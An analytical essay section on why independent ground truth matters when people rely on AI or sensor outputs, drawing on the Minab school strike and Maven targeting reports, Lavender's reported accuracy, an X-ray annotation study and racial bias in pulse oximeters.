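Independent ground truth is essential here too. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 secondary-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI trained on labels from a public collection. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as measured against the collection's labels. The researchers then asked one radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the same images as a panel, without seeing the labels or the AI's answers.

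The panel considered 23 of the 50 images indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. Whether the students relied on the AI too much or too little depended on how the researchers treated the indeterminate images. The panel's members often disagreed before they conferred, so their grades were not certain either. But under the original labels, a student could be marked right for sharing the AI's error and wrong for spotting it.

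The field trial would have to be large. The researchers would need about 290 cases of wrong advice in each group to tell whether a change in the display or the training reduces the share that users follow from 30% to 20%. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, that means about 5,800 cases per group. The trial would need still more because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

If trained users caught most of the confident errors even without the independent source, Kahn and colleagues' trust in education would have much stronger support. If only the users with the source caught them, an organisation would benefit more from buying independent information than from further training. If users with the source still followed the system, neither measure would be enough, and the case for keeping such systems out of the gravest decisions would be stronger.

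## Whether data are checked independently under operational pressure

Kahn and colleagues expect trained people to catch wrong outputs, but their critics doubt that reviewers have independent information or the time to use it. The best-documented recent case relevant to this dispute is the missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so much of what the public knows comes from unnamed officials. Hospitals are a useful comparison because doctors can check a biased sensor against a blood test.

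### What is established about the strike

Livingstone reports that the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school was hit on the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran.

The evidence that US forces carried out the Minab strike is strong. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the mission concluded US forces had acted recklessly.

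The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Adm. Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World. President Trump said in early summer that he did not think American forces had done it. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*.

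The death toll is uncertain. The UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave higher figures, which news organisations report differently. Cohen gives 168 children and 14 adults, while Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives 168 people, most of them children. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that there was still no complete list of the dead.

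O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Bloomberg had reported in October that senior officials planned to wait until after the 3 November midterm elections.

### An outdated record and the warnings about it

The site changed long before the strike. In the timeline below, the information for 2013 and 2016 comes from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), for 2018 from Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), for 2019 from The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, and for 2025 from Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026).

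| Date | Evidence about the site |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Satellite images show the school and the base in one compound |
| 2016 | Images show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school |
| 2018 | An image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | A US intelligence analyst notes the changes |
| December 2025 | An image shows people in front of the walled-off school |

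The analyst's note never reached commanders because the analyst entered it in a tool with no link to the official target database. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on staff typing in changes. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated its entry.

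The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and playground markings were already visible, so its age cannot fully explain the mistake. Someone may have used it only to locate a building that the database already listed as military. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a similar point. Reviewers with outdated information who did not compare old images with new ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

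Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. Two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike. If the sources are right, the software had detected that the data were old.

US targeting doctrine also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM used it.

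### What Bloomberg reported and Palantir disputes

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. EconoTimes and Erfan, a partisan newsletter, summarise it. The officials described Maven, the targeting platform built by the software company Palantir, as one part of a longer chain of failures:

1. Military records still listed the school site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.
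2. Maven included the site among those it recommended attacking on the first day.
3. Some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Some expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do for Minab.
4. No specialist in civilian harm assessed the site.

The last failure came after the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and left one person on CENTCOM's team. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the programme those specialists had worked on. It ran from 2022 to 2025 and called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. Such a map could have provided a separate, recent observation of the site, which the target database lacked.

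Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements are compatible with the officials' account, since Maven could have worked as designed and still recommended the school. Erfan treats Maven's new ability to flag inconsistencies as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike, but adding a function does not show that the earlier version malfunctioned.

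Some headlines, such as IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), go further than the reporting. That article's own summary also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts, and Bloomberg described Maven as informing a human decision. In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error, not new technology.

CNN's sources describe warnings that commanders bypassed, while Bloomberg's describe staff who expected a warning that never came. The accounts may differ because the sources are talking about different software, or about different people using the same software. Chennamkulath (2026) cautions in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that some details will rest on officials' accounts until the Pentagon publishes its report.

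The public also does not know who approved the strike, what that person saw, or how long the review took. Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that Maven used at the time. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times writes that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

### How much time there was to check

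US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. In the opinion essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla assumes about 500 a day and calculates that this allows just under three minutes for each target.

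That division probably understates the time available, because many people can work at once and planners can study a fixed building long before a war. If comparing an old satellite image of a site with a new one takes half an hour, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one working week for 13 people. The order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, according to Erfan, but the Minab site had been in the database for more than ten years.

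At Minab, the data could have been checked before the time pressure began. Time pressure is a better excuse when the target is a moving vehicle that may disappear within minutes. The Decoder quotes Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, as saying that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, so CENTCOM may have lacked people with the skills to do the checking.

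### What the strike shows about confidence

None of these accounts mentions a confidence score for the school, so the case can't show that an inflated score persuaded anyone or that a better-calibrated one would have prevented the strike. It does show that a false record can pass through software that works correctly. If the program's task is to match a location to a database entry, it may find the right entry with 99% confidence even when that entry is wrong about the building.

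A human decision does not correct the record either. The person has to add information the record lacks, from a source such as a recent image or a call to another analyst, or act on a warning about the record's age. Similarly, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

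The same kind of failure happened before AI was used in targeting. In May 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, and that none of the databases used to check the target had the embassy's correct location. China rejected the explanation. If Tenet's account is right, the planners checked the target, but the check was not independent because every database had the same gap.

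AI can still make an old problem worse by processing records faster. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors. He thinks whether anyone checks the answer afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine decides.

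### The checks added after Minab

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World, relaying Bloomberg, reports that Maven can now help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use, and that the military has added more intelligence from public sources. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

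Whether the new check is independent depends on what information it uses. If Maven only rereads the target database, it will retrieve the same wrong entry. It might find a contradiction if engineers have connected it to the tools that hold analysts' notes, such as the one from 2019. A new satellite image and many public sources would each be a separate observation of the building. Reuters (2026) found from archived copies that the school had its own website, so an internet search might have exposed the error.

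Public sources have weaknesses too. Some copy each other, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school to protect it. But if a planner uses public information only to pause a strike, the risk from an error in it is missing a target rather than killing children.

The new check could also make people less careful. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 20 outdated entries, and staff who review every entry catch 10 of them. If staff stop reviewing entries that the software has not flagged, the number of outdated entries caught will depend on how many the software flags.

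| Checking method | Outdated entries that remain |
|---|---|
| Staff alone | 10 |
| Software that catches 15, with staff reviewing only flagged entries | 5 |
| Software that catches 8, with staff reviewing only flagged entries | 12 |

No published account gives the share of outdated entries that the new version catches. CENTCOM could measure it by adding old entries for sites whose current use analysts have established separately. Until it does, staff have no basis for treating an unflagged target as verified, as some reportedly did before Minab.

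### Public figures for Maven and Lavender

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are now dated. Military Times repeats Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

These figures, which critics cite as evidence that Maven is unreliable, measure how well software recognised objects in images. They provide little evidence about the version used in 2026 and even less about Minab, where the reported problem was a database entry. Perfect image recognition would not have changed that entry unless someone had applied it to a recent picture. The figures also contain no confidence scores, so they cannot be used to assess Maven's calibration.

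Accuracy in tests also differs from accuracy in strikes. CENTCOM's chief technology officer said in February 2024 that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for that month's strikes in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, reports put civilian deaths at up to three, and the Pentagon later admitted to one. Neither count measures how many of the targets were correct.

The public accuracy figure for Lavender, the Israeli program, comes from anonymous sources. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers and reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. According to his sources, officers manually checked a sample of several hundred people and found the program right about 90% of the time. The army then authorised its wide use. At its peak, Lavender had marked up to 37,000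 people as suspected militants.

If the 90% accuracy rate applied to all of them, about 3,700 were not militants. That is uncertain, because the sources also said the army changed the score at which a person counted as a militant. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them, so the error rate would probably rise. One source said the training data had included civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. Officers who used the same loose definition to check the sample would have counted some of those errors as correct.

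The Israeli army disputed the account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and said its software is a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. The army has not published the sample, the threshold or the results of later checks, so outsiders cannot resolve the dispute.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip that shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and manufacturers have often calibrated the devices on mostly light-skinned volunteers, so the reading can be too high in patients with darker skin. A laboratory can check the reading with a blood gas test, which measures oxygen directly in blood from an artery.

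In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues counted how often a blood test showed oxygen saturation below 88% when the oximeter had shown 92–96%, a range that usually seems safe.

| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 tests (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 tests (3.6%) |
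| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 tests (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 tests (6.2%) |

The oximeter missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients, though race is only a rough stand-in for skin colour. Doctors order blood gases mainly for patients they are worried about, so the percentages probably do not apply to everyone who wears an oximeter.

These errors carry over into any score based on the readings. Suppose a program uses the Michigan data to estimate the chance that a patient whose sensor reads 92–96% has a true level of at least 88%. If it ignores race, it will report about 95%, which is right on average. But the actual chance is 96% for White patients and 88% for Black patients, so the program is overconfident for Black patients, whose readings are biased.

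NEWS2, a simple score that British hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse, has the same weakness. It gives 3 points for an oxygen reading of 91% or less and 1 point for 94–95%. If a patient has 4 points from other signs and a true oxygen level of 91%, the correct total is 7, which calls for an emergency response. But if the oximeter shows 94%, the total is 5, which calls only for an urgent review.

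The bias has affected treatment. A 2022 study in JAMA Internal Medicine by Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues examined patients with Covid-19 whose estimated true oxygen levels qualified them for treatment. At any given time, doctors relying on oximeters were 29% less likely to have recognised this in Black patients than in White patients. Among patients they eventually recognised as eligible, the typical delay was an hour longer for Black patients.

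The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned about the problem in 2021. Its older guidance had recommended testing each device on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025 it published draft guidance that proposed testing on at least 150 people, with measured skin tones across the whole range. Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, and hospitals can keep using their existing oximeters.

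### Ground truth in hospitals and in war

Blood gas tests made the oximeter's bias measurable because they do not rely on the oximeter. Amal Jubran and Martin Tobin reported in 1990 that oximeters were less accurate in Black patients, but the FDA did not warn the public until a pandemic prompted it to thirty years later. Hospitals held thousands of paired measurements in the meantime, but this ground truth was not enough without someone to compare the measurements by group and regulators to act on the result.

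A doctor who doubts an oximeter reading can usually get a blood test result within minutes and change the treatment. A commander has no exact equivalent. A new image or a drone can't always reveal what is happening inside a building, and a strike can't be reversed. No published figures show how often commanders get independent confirmation before they attack.

Checks after a strike often don't test whether the target was correctly identified. Cohen explains that the first two stages of the US military's damage assessment focus on whether a weapon hit and damaged the intended target. A missile that destroys the intended building can pass that test even if the building was a school. If a program were trained or evaluated on such outcomes, its recommendation would be counted as correct.

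The third stage is closer to an independent check. Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened. According to CNN's sources, commanders almost always order this review after a noteworthy strike but had not ordered one for Minab by early July. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and had to be independent of agencies that might share the blame. That is a reasonable argument for using a different investigator, but it does not explain why the results remain secret.

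Analysts may also face pressure not to check the data. A year earlier, the same agency's third-stage analysis had found that US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites did less damage than Trump had claimed. The finding angered the White House, and the agency's director later lost his job.

The Minab strike received attention because the victims were children and the building was recognisable as a school. If a missile had hit an empty clinic, or a family wrongly listed as fighters, there might have been no journalists, satellite analysis or UN inquiry. Known mistakes are therefore a poor guide to the error rate. Still, ground truth can be easier to get than one might expect given wartime secrecy. Amnesty International found the Minab school in a commercial satellite image taken three months before the strike.

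### Records that would settle the question

A military could find out how well its checks work by keeping five kinds of record for every recommended target, including the targets that people reject.

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The score and ranking each user saw, if any | Do high scores match results, and do users follow them when they are wrong? |
| The date of the last real observation behind each entry | How quickly do entries go out of date? |
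| Each warning, who overrode it and the reason given | Do people bypass warnings more often under pressure? |
| The sources each reviewer opened and the time spent | Do reviewers add independent information? |
| The site's actual use, established without the target database | How often were the system and the reviewer right? |

Targeting software probably captures much of the first four already, since it has to display the scores and record who approved what, but the fifth takes extra work. For fixed sites, analysts could examine archived satellite images from just before each strike, without seeing what the database had listed. They should do the same for a random sample of rejected targets, because otherwise nobody will know how often people rejected correct recommendations.

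The samples need not be huge. If 5% of entries more than five years old were wrong, compared with 1% of newer ones, checking about 300 of each would probably reveal the difference. The 13,000 targets struck in Iran would be more than enough, and the Pentagon could publish the error rates without revealing any locations. But it may be moving away from such checks. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon has cut the staff who worked to protect civilians, scrapped a records database, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.
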